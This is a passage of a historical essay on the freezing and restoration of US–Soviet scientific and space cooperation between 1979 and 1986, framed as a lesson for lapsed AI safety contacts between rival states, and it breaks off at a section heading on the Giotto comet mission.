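# How US–Soviet science and space cooperation was restored under Gorbachev, and what it suggests for AI safety channels that lapse

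## What was frozen, and what was still in force in 1984

US–Soviet scientific cooperation consisted of government agreements, academy exchanges and joint research projects that began in 1958. It shrank sharply between 1980 and 1982, when the United States responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland by letting some agreements expire and reducing activity under the rest. Most of it resumed between 1985 and 1988, after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. This history matters for AI safety because scientists and officials in rival states, above all the United States and China, have opened contacts that a political crisis could close. How quickly these contacts can restart may depend on what survives the break. Much of the US–Soviet cooperation had survived by 1984, even though relations were still bad.

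### How the agreements fitted together

In January 1958 the two governments signed a general agreement on exchanges in culture, technology and education. It included, at Soviet request, a clause for a separate programme between the US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The academies settled the terms in 1959, according to the National Research Council's *U.S.–Soviet Scientific Cooperation in the Age of Confrontation* (2004). A series of general agreements covering science, performing arts and student places followed and lasted until 1979.

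Science acquired a much larger framework of its own during détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s. Around three summits between President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the governments signed eleven agreements on scientific and technical cooperation. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a chapter in a 1985 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives them by year:

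- 1972: space, science and technology, environmental protection, medical science and public health
- 1973: agriculture, the world ocean, transportation, peaceful uses of atomic energy
- 1974: housing and other construction, energy, artificial heart research

(The "science and technology" agreement was one of the eleven, with its own projects, and not a name for the set.)

Each of these was an umbrella agreement, a treaty-level text in which two governments authorise cooperation in a whole field and leave the projects for later. Under each one, bodies such as NASA and the Soviet Academy made lower-ranking agreements with each other, called agency-level arrangements. Joint working groups, made up of specialists from both countries and kept in place as standing bodies, were responsible for the projects.

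The layers could also appear in a different order. NASA and the Soviet Academy signed their arrangement in January 1971, sixteen months before the space umbrella agreement. NASA's negotiators insisted on specific goals because looser agreements in 1962 had disappointed them. The two bodies set up five joint working groups, which covered weather satellites, meteorological rockets, the natural environment, the exploration of near-Earth space and the planets, and space biology and medicine. The umbrella agreement of May 1972 gave this work both governments' backing for five years and added a joint docking flight, which the Apollo and Soyuz crews carried out in July 1975.

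Work under an agreement could also continue when its senior committee was inactive. The atomic energy agreement provided for a joint committee of senior officials to meet every year, but it last met in April 1978. Five years later, the US Department of Energy reported in a memorandum that the work had continued successfully without it (Reagan Library, *Treaties & Agreements* files, atomic energy folder). Fusion researchers had a separate coordinating committee, set up under a ten-year protocol of 1974, which had met every year except 1980. The agreement also allowed protocols and contracts already under way to run to completion if the governments ended it.

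### The two breaks

Talks on renewing the general exchanges agreement had already broken down in late 1979 when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December. President Jimmy Carter's administration then ended the talks, which stopped a series of agreements that had begun in 1958. The administration also cut money and support for work under all eleven scientific agreements and barred high-level meetings with Soviet officials about carrying them out. The National Academy of Sciences separately suspended its joint workshops over the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

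The other break followed martial law in Poland in December 1981. President Ronald Reagan held Moscow responsible and announced that the United States would let the space, energy, and science and technology agreements expire, which they did in May, June and July 1982. The five-year terms of the agreements on the environment, health and artificial heart research ended in those same months, but the United States extended all three to 1987.

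After that the administration stopped cutting the framework. In December 1982 it decided to let the agriculture agreement renew automatically, and in January 1983 Reagan's directive on Soviet policy, NSDD-75, ruled out dismantling the exchanges any further. State Department officials argued that keeping an agreement in force let them restrict or expand cooperation as politics changed. John Lenczowski of the National Security Council staff complained that near-automatic extensions helped legitimize the Soviet regime.

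Some cooperation was lost despite the policy. In June 1983 Secretary of State George Shultz offered Moscow talks on a new general exchanges agreement, and the Soviet government accepted on 15 July. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Washington halted preparations for the talks and gave up on renewing the transportation agreement.

### The inventory

The fullest evidence of what remained comes from the files of Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the National Security Council staff. Two undated papers in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* files, whose contents date them to early 1984, describe which agreements the government had renewed, let lapse or left idle. A draft general agreement in the exchanges folder of the same files lists the seven scientific agreements still in force, with their dates. The State Department sent it to the White House on 23 March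 1984. The table combines these three documents with a 1983 report to Congress and announcements up to the end of June 1984. The last column compares American participation in 1982 and 1979 where the State Department gave a figure.

| Agreement | First signed | Term | State in mid-1984 | 1982 participation, share of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General exchanges | 1958 | Ended 1979 | Lapsed; new US draft ready | – |
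| Space | 1972 | Ended May 1982 | Lapsed | – |
| Energy | 1974 | Ended 28 June 1982 | Lapsed | 0% |
| Science and technology | 1972 | Ended 7 July 1982 | Lapsed | 11% |
| Transportation | 1973 | Up for renewal 19 June 1983 | Lapsed after the US broke off renewal | 50% |
| Agriculture | 1973 | To 19 June 1988 | In force, run down almost to nothing | 21% |
| World ocean | 1973 | To 15 December 1984 | In force, run down; renewal under review | 5% |
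| Environmental protection | 1972 | To 23 May 1987 | In force, run down | 45% |
| Medical science and public health | 1972 | To 23 May 1987 | In force, run down | 54% (with artificial heart) |
| Artificial heart research | 1974 | To 28 June 1987 | In force, run down | 54% (with health) |
| Atomic energy | 1973 | To 20 June 1986 | Renewed 1983; activity reduced | 75% |
| Housing and other construction | 1974 | To 28 June 1989 | Renewed; run down | – |
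| Economic, industrial and technical cooperation | 1974 | Up for renewal June 1984 | Ten-year renewal initialled | – |
| Fisheries | 1976 | To 31 December 1985 | Renewed | – |
| Incidents at sea | 1972 | Three more years agreed | Renewed | – |
| Memorandum between the US National Bureau of Standards and the Soviet Academy | Under the science and technology agreement | – | US approved renewal | – |
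| Interacademy programme | 1959 | – | Running, without joint workshops | – |

Other papers confirm the renewals. The atomic energy agreement was due to expire on 21 June 1983. White House approval for an extension, in the second atomic energy folder of the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements*, is dated 23 June, two days after that. The governments still extended the agreement by notes of 5 July and 1 August, which the State Department's *Atomic energy* (1985) prints as a treaty document. So an agreement could be extended after its expiry date if both governments wanted to keep it. For housing, the 1983 report to Congress gives an expiry date of June 1984 and the March 1984 draft gives June 1989, so the renewal came between the two documents. Reagan (1984) sent the fisheries extension to Congress on 8 May.

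A draft general agreement of 26 August 1983, in the Reagan Library (1983), lists transportation among the scientific agreements still in force. The draft of March 1984, written after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, leaves it out.

State Department officials put activity under the seven surviving agreements at less than 20 percent of the 1979 level, but four of the table's five figures for these agreements are above 20 percent. The report to Congress compared the seven with a year when all eleven agreements were running, which is the most likely reason for the difference. Participation is a poor guide to value. The ocean agreement had the steepest fall in participation of the surviving agreements, yet in 1982 it put 13 American scientists on a Soviet research ship and saved the US oceanographic agency about $1.25 million. In 1983 it produced only a few routine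 visits.

### Lapse, suspension and running down

An agreement lapses when its term ends without renewal. A suspension is a government's order to stop work or negotiations, which that government can withdraw. Governments run down an agreement when they keep it in force but cut its meetings, visits, funding or the rank of its delegates. All three can look like a freeze from outside, but they differ considerably in what they leave for a later government to resume.

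In one of the early 1984 papers, officials proposed small administrative steps for the agreements still in force, such as naming an American co-chairman, rescheduling a cancelled visit or letting two executive secretaries meet. They listed space, transportation and basic science separately, as candidates for new agreements. Those would need a new text, a new review of what the Soviet side might learn from the work, and a negotiation in which either side could demand more. For basic science, the officials wanted something narrower than the expired science and technology agreement. The later history of that agreement shows how long such a replacement could take.

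Some cooperation continued after agreements lapsed. The Bureau of Standards memorandum remained in force after the umbrella agreement above it ended, and some joint work in space went on without an agreement. Projects could also move between agreements. Officials proposed moving research on polymer concretes from the lapsed science and technology agreement to the housing agreement. The American participant had used information from that research to win a contract for building MX missile bases. But the space working groups ceased to exist and nobody started new joint projects, so the two sides lost the habit of planning together even where particular experiments survived.

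Agricultural cooperation was first suspended and then ran down. Washington stopped all activity under the agreement in January 1980, and nothing happened in fiscal year 1981. The Department of Agriculture later wanted its crop observers back in Soviet fields, but lifting the suspension was not enough. Papers in the agriculture folder of the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* record that Moscow held out for a full meeting of the joint commission before settling for a working-level one in Moscow in 1982. Two American teams travelled that August, and one brought home more than 500 varieties of wild forage plants for about $9,300.

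The agreement then stalled again. The ban on high-level contacts kept the joint committee, which met at under-secretary level, from meeting, and Soviet officials would not pursue most activities without it. Secretary of Agriculture John Block went to Moscow in 1983 to sign a grain agreement, yet his subordinates could not meet their Soviet counterparts to plan research. In April 1984 Matlock recommended letting the committee meet.

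Another risk of suspension is that the agreement's term keeps running. The State Department noted in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron June 1983* (1983) that work under the transportation agreement had stopped by 1983 in every area except civil aviation, though the structure was intact on paper. The agreement needed deliberate renewal, and it lapsed when Washington suspended that step.

Of the ways cooperation can decline, letting it run down leaves the most in place: a legal text, a list of committees, and an agency with a reason to care. But these also weaken through disuse. State Department officials wrote of five agreements that "we have retained the cooperative structure while watching them atrophy". They warned that existing projects would finish over the next three years and that nobody would start others without direction from the administration. The fusion exchanges suggest that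 specialists' interest fades when exchanges stop and can return when they resume. By the Department of Energy's account, most American participants saw the exchange as a burden in 1979 and still did when it resumed in 1982, but supported it after eleven exchanges that year. The department was arguing for renewal when it wrote this, so its account should be treated with some caution, but it had little reason to invent the earlier reluctance.

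### The speech of 27 June 1984

On 27 June 1984, more than eight months before Gorbachev took office, Reagan spoke at the White House to participants in a conference on US–Soviet exchanges. He said that the United States was ready to negotiate a new general exchanges agreement and had taken steps to revive four scientific agreements, on environmental protection, housing, health and agriculture. All four were still in force, but he said activity under them had waned because their joint committees had not met to plan projects, and that the United States had now proposed preparing for such meetings (Reagan Library, 1984). He did not mention that American policy had helped to stop the meetings. A few months earlier, State Department officials had written privately that the ban on high-level contacts had "beheaded" the American side.

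He also reported that renewals of several other agreements were in progress, and promised to consider the ocean agreement carefully before it expired in December. He did not offer to restore the three agreements that had lapsed in 1982. He proposed a single joint space exercise, a simulated rescue by astronauts and cosmonauts. He tied the prospects for wider cooperation to the treatment of Sakharov and other dissidents, and admitted that Moscow had rejected some of his proposals, at least for the moment.

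An American presidential election was also little more than four months away. Mikhail Milstein, a retired Soviet general at a Moscow research institute, had recently told the Washington analyst Harlan Ullman that the Soviet Union would do nothing to help Reagan win it, but Ullman came away with the impression that Moscow might move in about a year if the United States took some symbolic step. Ullman conceded in his letter, in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron June 1984* (1984), that one conversation is not hard evidence. The administration went ahead anyway, and by 12 July it had given Moscow a draft exchanges agreement and expected formal talks to begin soon, according to *Culture talks for U.S. Russia* (1984), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press.

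## The general exchanges agreement signed at Geneva in November 1985

Reagan's offer of June 1984 took almost seventeen months to become an agreement. Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed it in Geneva on 21 November 1985, at the end of the first meeting between Reagan and Gorbachev. The agreement replaced the one that had ended in 1979. Its title listed "Scientific, Technical, Educational, Cultural and Other Fields", but most of it dealt with culture and education.

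### The Moscow talks of 1984

The State Department had cabled instructions to its embassy in Moscow on 4 May 1984, seven weeks before Reagan's speech. The cable, now in the Reagan Library's *Treaties & Agreements* files, made Ambassador Arthur Hartman head of the delegation. His deputy Raymond Benson, the embassy's counsellor for press and cultural affairs, ran the sessions. Aleksandr Churlin, deputy chief of the foreign ministry's cultural relations department, led the Soviet team.

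The US government wanted an official agreement partly to regain control of exchanges that were continuing without one. In a March 1984 strategy paper, also in the Reagan Library, State Department officials warned that Soviet organisations could arrange tours with private American sponsors while the Soviet government kept American performers out. They therefore wanted strict reciprocity, and they also wanted the talks held in Moscow, where Soviet negotiators could get decisions from senior officials quickly.

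The top two American priorities were to restart the travelling exhibitions about American life, which millions of Soviet citizens had visited, and to put American officials, including the president, on Soviet television. The department was prepared to refuse an agreement if Moscow offered too little on these, and it told the embassy to make that clear.

The instructions mentioned science mainly to limit it. The embassy was to guard against unauthorised transfers of technology and to seek a rule that no more than half of the researchers from either side work in the natural and physical sciences. The researchers travelled through the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), a private American organisation that ran academic exchanges largely with government money.

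By 27 September the teams had met ten times. They went through each government's draft article by article. Both drafts borrowed heavily from earlier agreements, so the teams had no trouble with large parts of them. In the tenth session alone, they largely agreed on eight articles.

The failed talks of 1979 had also left a set of draft texts. Churlin argued several times that both governments had largely accepted them and should start from them. Benson replied that nobody had agreed to anything in 1979. He had a practical reason to resist, because the embassy considered the Soviet drafts restrictive. The old drafts saved both teams some writing but also gave the Soviet team a position to defend.

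The two sides disagreed most clearly about television. The Americans proposed at least six official appearances a year by each country on the other's national television, including one by each head of state. Churlin did not object in principle to foreigners appearing, but he said Gosteleradio, the Soviet state broadcaster, could not accept a fixed number, and he called the American wording unacceptable. He also refused any commitment to give foreign journalists access to information.

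Benson and Churlin disagreed about how much detail on exhibitions the main text should include. Benson called exhibitions the "irreducible core" of any exchanges agreement and wanted the numbers in the main text. Churlin preferred a general sentence there, with the numbers in a separate programme. He complained that many Soviet cities had nowhere to put a travelling exhibition, and that an American one in Zaporozhe had occupied the local sports hall for three months. Benson answered that the United States was always ready to bring a geodesic dome as a venue.

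The teams also disagreed over how much the agreement should focus on science. The Russian word *nauka* includes the humanities and social sciences, which the English word "science" usually does not. Churlin read one of the articles on research as covering only science and technology, and Benson insisted on naming the other fields. The wording mattered because it affected who would travel. The embassy believed the Soviet team feared losing a text it could cite when proposing scientists and engineers for exchange places. The Americans wanted more historians, social scientists and younger scholars.

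Smaller disputes took up whole sessions. On 12 September the teams spent two hours on the safety of Soviet visitors. Churlin wanted them protected from violence, anti-Soviet groups and "provocations" by American intelligence services, but Benson would not promise to restrict lawful groups. In early October the teams argued over visas for artists whom the American ambassador had invited as personal guests. The Soviet authorities had recently turned many of them away. The teams did make progress on ordinary visas, and Churlin welcomed a deadline of ten working days, subject to his consular colleagues' approval.

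### What the summit changed

By early October 1984 the negotiators had worked through nearly all of the general agreement, but the two sides did not sign it for another thirteen months. They still had to settle the numbers in the programme, which explains part of the delay. Churlin had suggested a larger reason on 25 September, when he said that relations were rather poor and that it would be best to wait and see how they developed before widening cooperation. Benson wanted the agreement to help improve relations: "Let's not enshrine a state of poor relations in any new agreement."

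The summit gave both governments a deadline and an occasion for signing, and the final terms look like the kind of compromise a deadline encourages. Moscow accepted official television appearances, which Churlin had resisted, but only as a principle, and Washington got its travelling exhibitions. The summit's influence is inferred from the timing and the terms, but it fits the record of 1984 better than slow drafting does, since the old texts had made most of the drafting quick. The decision to sign came only after Gorbachev had taken office and agreed to meet Reagan.

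### The text and its programme

The agreement came in two parts, both of which the American Society of International Law reprinted in *Union of Soviet Socialist Republics–United States* (1986). The general agreement set out the fields of exchange and the rules for them. An attached programme for 1986–88 contained the details and quotas. It began a year later than the Americans had planned in May 1984, when they intended a programme for 1985–87.

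The general agreement ran for six years, like its 1973 predecessor. Yale Richmond was a former American diplomat who had worked on exchanges with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe for more than twenty years. In *The Reagan-Gorbachev Summit*, he called it the longest cultural agreement to date, presumably referring to the length of its text.

The table below compares what is known of earlier agreements with the American proposals of 1984 and the outcome. The last column is based on *US-USSR General Exchanges Agreement* (1985), a White House fact sheet for the press at Geneva.

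| Subject | Earlier agreements | American proposal, 1984 | Outcome, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Six years in 1973 | Six years | Six years |
| Travelling exhibitions | Four in six years, each in six cities | At least four in six years, each in six cities | Exhibitions in both countries, with guides who speak the language |
| Official television appearances | In the 1958 agreement, later dropped | At least six a year | Accepted as a principle |
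| Major performing groups, each way | – | At least ten in three years | At least ten |
| Individual performers, each way | – | At least twenty in three years | At least ten |
| Academic exchanges | Continued after 1979 in smaller numbers | Equal numbers, at most half in the natural and physical sciences | 40 long-term IREX researchers and 15 Fulbright teaching professors |

The Americans had also proposed a cultural centre with a public library in each capital. They expected Moscow to refuse and included the idea mainly as something to bargain with. Churlin's Soviet team was unwilling, and the White House summary did not mention the centres.

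The State Department told its negotiators that the American drafts were generally similar to previous agreements, apart from the cultural centres. In a February 1984 memorandum to Hartman (Reagan Library, *Exchanges Agreement* file), Benson had recommended restoring several passages that the United States Information Agency had cut, on the grounds that both governments had accepted them before. The later American draft restored at least two of them, on teaching materials and film weeks. In Moscow, Benson defended other clauses, such as the one on annual reviews, by pointing out that every previous agreement had contained them.

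Benson told Churlin that the 1958 agreement and some other early ones had included television appearances by officials, and that the governments had later dropped them because they did not work. The White House presented these appearances as an addition, which was true in comparison with recent agreements. The Soviet team contributed a new article on links between archives, and the White House listed exchanges between archives as part of the outcome.

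Very little of the agreement was about science. In the American draft of August 1983, one of seventeen articles covered the specialised scientific agreements and another covered education and research together. Nearly all the others covered the administration of the exchanges or subjects such as performances, films, broadcasting, exhibitions, sport and visits by politicians. State Department officials wrote in March 1984 that separate agreements covered science and technology. The Geneva agreement did not restore the space, energy, or science and technology agreements that had lapsed in 1982.

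The scientific article did have some value. In it the governments reaffirmed their commitment to carry out the specialised agreements still in force. They also undertook to encourage separate agreements between the two countries' academies of sciences, and between the Soviet Academy and the American Council of Learned Societies, which represents the humanities and social sciences. This gave the academies official approval for their own agreement, but no projects or money. The governments could also cite the general agreement in narrower ones, as they did in the preamble to a later agreement on ocean studies, which the Marine Mammal Commission includes in its compendium of treaties.

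The agreement mainly affected culture and education. Since 1979 the two governments had handled tours and visits case by case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues*, published the day after the signing. The agreement set numbers for these exchanges, established common visa rules and provided for regular reviews of the whole programme.

### The separate initiatives and the talks of August 1986

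Reagan had wanted more than a revival of the old exchanges. A week before the signing he proposed to bring far more ordinary citizens into contact, and at Geneva he and Gorbachev endorsed a second, looser set of plans. The White House's *The President's People-to-People Initiatives* (1985) gives six:

- a yearly exchange of professors to teach history, culture and economics
- scholarships for the best students, lasting an academic year
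- more teaching of Russian in the United States and English in the Soviet Union
- joint cancer research
- joint work on educational software for schools
- more sports meetings, with more television coverage

Only the cancer research was a scientific project in the ordinary sense. The software work had technical content but was meant to improve school teaching.

These plans had no quotas. Reagan and Gorbachev told their agencies to develop programmes and promised to review the results when they next met. Reagan intended to appoint a senior official to work with private organisations, and his administration expected private donors to pay for the exchanges, according to Richmond.

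Officials from both countries spent a week in the summer of 1986 working out the details. On 5 August the White House announced that they had agreed on thirteen programmes in education, higher education, health, sport and culture, and were discussing about nineteen more. The Soviet delegation also met 28 private American organisations that would take part (Reagan Library, 1986). The announcement lists delegates from the ministries of foreign affairs, culture, education, higher education and health, and from the state sports committee, but none from the Academy of Sciences.

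The thirteen programmes came less than nine months after Geneva, which was quick by the standard of the previous talks, although the figure counts agreements to start programmes rather than actual visits. Some of these fields had old exchanges to build on, but the software project did not depend on any surviving agreement. The change in political direction probably did more for this part of the restart than anything left over from the 1970s.

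### The objection that exchanges favoured Moscow

Conservative critics thought the US government was repeating a mistake. On 9 January 1986 the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *US Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, by Mikhail Tsypkin, a specialist in Soviet studies. Tsypkin wrote that the Geneva agreement simply revived its predecessor. He complained that under the old exchanges the Soviet Union had sent scientists and engineers to study technology useful to its armed forces, while the typical American on a long visit had been a graduate student or young lecturer in Soviet politics, history, languages or culture.

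Tsypkin named Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute that trained military researchers, who spent 1976–77 at the University of Michigan studying fuel-air explosives. Gubin's host was a consultant to the US Navy on such weapons, and Gubin continued the work after going home. Another visitor, from the Leningrad Shipbuilding Institute, studied vehicles that fly just above the ground or water, a subject of interest to the Soviet military. Tsypkin also counted IREX visitors over the previous decade from ten institutes known for military research or training, and his figures add up to 36 people.

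He argued that Soviet theory was strong but Soviet industry had trouble turning it into equipment, and that reading American journals was no substitute for exchanges because practical know-how passes mostly through personal contact. He drew this point from Arthur Alexander, a RAND Corporation expert on Soviet weapons. American visitors learned less in return, because a 1983 Soviet law threatened up to eight years of hard labour for passing professional information to foreigners without permission.

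Richmond's *Soviet-American Cultural Exchanges* (1984), which Tsypkin himself used, gives part of an answer. Richmond reported that the academic programme run by IREX exchanged almost equal numbers between 1958 and 1983, with 1,742 Americans and 1,770 Soviet citizens taking part. He also cited Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency and deputy director of the CIA, who defended exchanges in 1983 by saying that they helped supply American intelligence agencies and the Foreign Service with specialists who knew Soviet society at first hand.

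Tsypkin's main point was about the kind of people each side sent, so equal numbers do not answer it. Inman's argument answers it better. If American historians and linguists later worked for their government, the United States gained from sending them even though they brought home no technology, and a comparison that counts only engineers will miss that gain. Tsypkin accepted that such visits were useful. He wanted much stricter screening of Soviet scientists, including a review by the Defense Department, but did not ask for exchanges to end.

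The Geneva terms offered some protection by giving both countries the same quotas for performers and requiring exhibitions in both directions. American negotiators had also sought the limit on natural scientists described above, so the State Department shared some of Tsypkin's concern. By his account, the department had already become more selective about visas, and IREX had persuaded Moscow to take more Americans who studied contemporary Soviet affairs.

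But reciprocity was hard to enforce because an agreement could bind the two governments, while much of American cultural life was outside the US government's control. Benson had warned in February 1984 that the government could not make an American museum delay a Soviet film week until Soviet hosts arranged an American one. It also could not easily stop American television networks from interviewing Soviet officials when no American had a matching appearance in Moscow.

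Tsypkin's objection applied better to the specialised scientific agreements than to the one signed at Geneva. In the late 1970s those agreements brought nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year to the United States, and the American agencies in charge did not always insist on full details about the visitors well in advance. He feared that the new agreement would encourage officials to promote exchanges at any cost, but he had no evidence of this yet.

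### The joint statement and fusion research

Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement also covered other scientific work (Reagan Library, 1985). They agreed to hold consultations on environmental projects in Moscow and Washington in 1986, under the 1972 agreement, which was still in force, and to resume cooperation against cancer. Neither step required a new umbrella agreement. The statement contained no agreement on space.

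The leaders also described recent visits by the heads of the agriculture, housing and environment ministries as useful. Washington had earlier barred high-level contacts of this kind. The visits covered three of the four fields in which Reagan had offered to revive cooperation in June 1984. In these fields the two governments could use agreements that had survived, and ministers had started meeting again before the summit.

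The statement's most lasting scientific result came from its final paragraph, in which the leaders called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei to release energy. They named no machine, budget or date. The Los Angeles Times included fusion among five "relatively minor issues" settled at Geneva. Citing a newspaper report from the week before the summit, Tsypkin wrote of a possible 35-year project costing the two countries at least $3.5 billion, and thought it could threaten American security.

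Fusion researchers could build on existing cooperation. The bilateral fusion programme had continued through the freeze under the atomic energy agreement. Since the late 1970s, American and Soviet specialists had also studied a possible joint reactor with European and Japanese colleagues at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. This third-party arrangement continued while relations between Washington and Moscow were at their worst. In 1988 the same four partners began designing a reactor together, under the name ITER.

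Construction took far longer to arrange. The partners completed several rounds of design, and the United States left the project in the late 1990s before rejoining in 2003. On 21 November 2006, exactly 21 years after the Geneva statement, seven members signed the agreement to build ITER in southern France: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

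## Space work that continued without an agreement, 1982–1986

The United States let its space cooperation agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in May 1982, although a government agreement on fusion research stayed in force throughout the freeze. American and Soviet space scientists still flew American experiments on Soviet satellites, exchanged data about Venus, worked together on Halley's Comet and helped run a rescue service that used satellites from both countries.

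John Zimmerman, a State Department official who dealt with the Soviet Union, reviewed US–Soviet space work in a memorandum of 16 January 1985, now in the Reagan Library's *Space Programs* folder. He wrote that bilateral projects were either private, with US government approval, or run under the 1971 arrangement between NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Much of the other work went through other countries. Zimmerman thought space might be the only field of exchange in which Americans worked with Soviet partners more through multilateral channels than bilateral ones.

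| Project | Route after May 1982 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Biosatellites | 1971 NASA–Soviet Academy arrangement | Soviet offer of 1974 |
| Venus data | Personal contacts and conferences | Talks in 1977 |
| American instruments on the Vega probes | West German and Hungarian partners | Probes launched December 1984 |
| Tracking for Halley's Comet | Informal group of four space agencies | Group formed 1981 |
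| COSPAS–SARSAT rescue satellites | Memorandum among agencies of four countries | Signed 1979 |

### The 1971 arrangement and the biosatellites

The 1971 arrangement continued after the space agreement ended. In March 1985 the State Department drafted a message to the Soviet government describing arrangements between NASA and the Academy as the basis for joint research since 1982. Zimmerman suggested that a future agency-level document would attract less attention than an agreement between governments, and so might suffer less if relations cooled again.

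The 1971 text provided for little more than a fuller and more regular exchange of information on biology and medicine, including medical data from crewed flights. The joint flights came out of the working group that the arrangement created. Its Soviet members unexpectedly offered at a 1974 meeting to carry American experiments on a biosatellite, an uncrewed spacecraft that takes animals and plants into orbit and brings them back. David Winter, NASA's director of life sciences, did not know whether he had the authority or the budget to accept. He agreed after talking it over for hours with Joseph Sharp of NASA's Ames Research Center, who told the story in NASA's *Life into Space* (2015).

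The offer suited NASA, which had no biosatellites of its own by then and flew no astronauts between 1975 and 1981. According to Whelan's *Soviet Space Cooperation In Biosatellite Programs*, written for the US Senate, the Soviet Union charged nothing for the flights of 1975 and 1977, and NASA spent only about $450,000 on the two together. The Americans sent self-contained packages to Moscow and stayed away from the launch and recovery sites. This left little opportunity for technology transfer, the main worry of American critics of exchanges.

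After a third flight in September 1979, the two sides were preparing one with monkeys for 1982. By October 1979, Soviet officials had accepted two of NASA's six proposals in principle. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Whelan described cooperation in the life sciences as apparently suspended.

The monkey flight went ahead without an agreement, about a year late. The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1514 on 14 December 1983, three and a half months after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The satellite carried two rhesus monkeys and ten pregnant rats for five days. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* lists four American medical research devices on board, while *US monkey and rat experiments flown on the Soviet Satellite Cosmos 1514* (Mains and Gomersall, 1986) lists five American experiments. The counts may differ only because the equipment was grouped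 differently.

Mains and Gomersall also report closer cooperation than on earlier flights, although the space agreement had lapsed by then. American specialists helped transfer data and specimens after the landing and studied the behaviour of newborn rats. Lyuba Serova, a developmental biologist in Moscow, remembered spending long days with an American colleague, Jeffrey Alberts, working out how to share the samples if only one rat gave birth.

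The State Department then wrote to NASA approving another flight. Cosmos 1667 launched on 10 July 1985, according to *Soviet Space Zoo Back; Questions Unanswered*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. The satellite stayed in orbit for a week and again carried American equipment for research on monkeys. Soviet doctors also continued to send bone scans of their Salyut space station crews to NASA.

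Sharp thought the biosatellite programme survived because the two sides had agreed on it before Reagan took office, and he honoured the agreement. The National Security Council still had to approve everything, and fears about technology ruled out some experiments. Sharp gave much of the credit to Oleg Gazenko, who directed the Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow and, in Sharp's words, "kept it all together". Sharp's memory was not perfect. He also said that every other joint programme from the Nixon years had died, but seven of the eleven agreements were still in force.

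The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985) reports that American researchers at a May 1984 workshop gave similar reasons for the success in life sciences. They said the two countries had complementary abilities, the instruments seldom involved sensitive technology, the scientific aims were narrow, and officials were free to carry out plans. The people involved had also come to trust one another over many years.

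These conditions probably mattered as much as the legal text. After 1982, the 1971 arrangement supported a continuing series of joint flights only in biology and medicine. It allowed cooperation to continue where scientists in both countries already had a good reason for it.

### Data from Venus and the Moon

The exchange of Venus data was much less formal. *Soviet Space Cooperation on Lunar Planetary Activities* traces it to informal talks in Moscow in November 1977, held after delays caused by Soviet officials' dislike of discussing future missions. By the early 1980s, the Soviets were using data from NASA's Pioneer Venus spacecraft to help choose landing sites for their Venera probes.

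After the agreement lapsed, leading Soviet scientists came to American conferences and universities to present radar data from Venera 15 and 16, which were orbiting Venus. Researchers continued to exchange American measurements of the planet's surface heights and Soviet measurements of its atmospheric chemistry. They also worked together on Venusian lightning, the solar wind around the planet and landing sites for the next Venera mission. The Americans particularly valued this material because much of it was unpublished. Zimmerman wrote that the Soviet radar work was so successful that the United States had to update the equipment for its own mission.

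Private contacts also supported other work. One American researcher received photographs of the Moon from Moscow and hoped to combine them with Apollo pictures in a single lunar coordinate system. The California Institute of Technology and Moscow State University continued joint theoretical work on gravity under their own agreement from the late 1970s. In early 1985, a climate working group under the surviving environmental agreement discussed using satellite data to study clouds and hurricanes.

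Many of the Americans involved noticed that their Soviet colleagues became more open from about 1983, a year after the space agreement had lapsed. But when scientists organised a worldwide network to track the Vega probes, Soviet security rules still prevented the Soviet members from giving the exact positions of their stations, which made their data less useful for calculations.

Private exchanges also worried the State Department. Zimmerman warned that, without active official cooperation, private organisations were setting up projects that could move beyond the government's direct influence. His colleagues had made much the same complaint about cultural tours in 1984.

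### American instruments on a Soviet comet mission

In December 1984 the Soviet Union launched two probes, Vega 1 and Vega 2, to fly past Venus in June 1985 and meet Halley's Comet in March 1986. The United States did not plan to send its own spacecraft to Halley, and Zimmerman thought working on Vega might be the only way for Americans to take part directly.

Three instruments designed and built in the United States went on the mission:

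- a dust counter by John Simpson of the University of Chicago, to measure particles in the comet's tail
- a spectrometer by John Hsieh of the University of Arizona, to analyse neutral gas from the comet
- a nephelometer by Boris Ragent of NASA's Ames Research Center, to study particles in the clouds of Venus

Simpson's counter flew as part of a West German package, through the Max Planck Institute. Hsieh's and Ragent's instruments went through Hungary, which was participating in the mission. Two rivals can cooperate this way through the agreements each has with a third party. Simpson needed an understanding with the West Germans, and they needed one with the Soviet mission, but NASA and the Soviet space authorities did not have to sign anything with each other.

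The method let both governments avoid an awkward decision. Washington did not have to revive the space agreement it had let lapse over Poland, and the State Department could approve Simpson's request in 1984 as a private activity. Moscow did not officially recognise that Americans were participating. Zimmerman wrote, apparently with some amusement, of "collusion" by NASA's leaders, who had helped scientists set up similar arrangements with French, Hungarian "and even Bulgarian" partners.

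A direct request could take longer. NASA also wanted to supply equipment for a 1988 Soviet mission to Mars and its moon Phobos. In January 1985 it was still waiting for the Defense Department to finish an overdue review of the equipment, even though it was a standard type from the mid-1970s.

Third-party arrangements depended on a country that both sides would work with and that had its own place on the mission. They also left the American scientists with no official standing with the Soviet side if something went wrong.

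### Guiding Giotto to the comet

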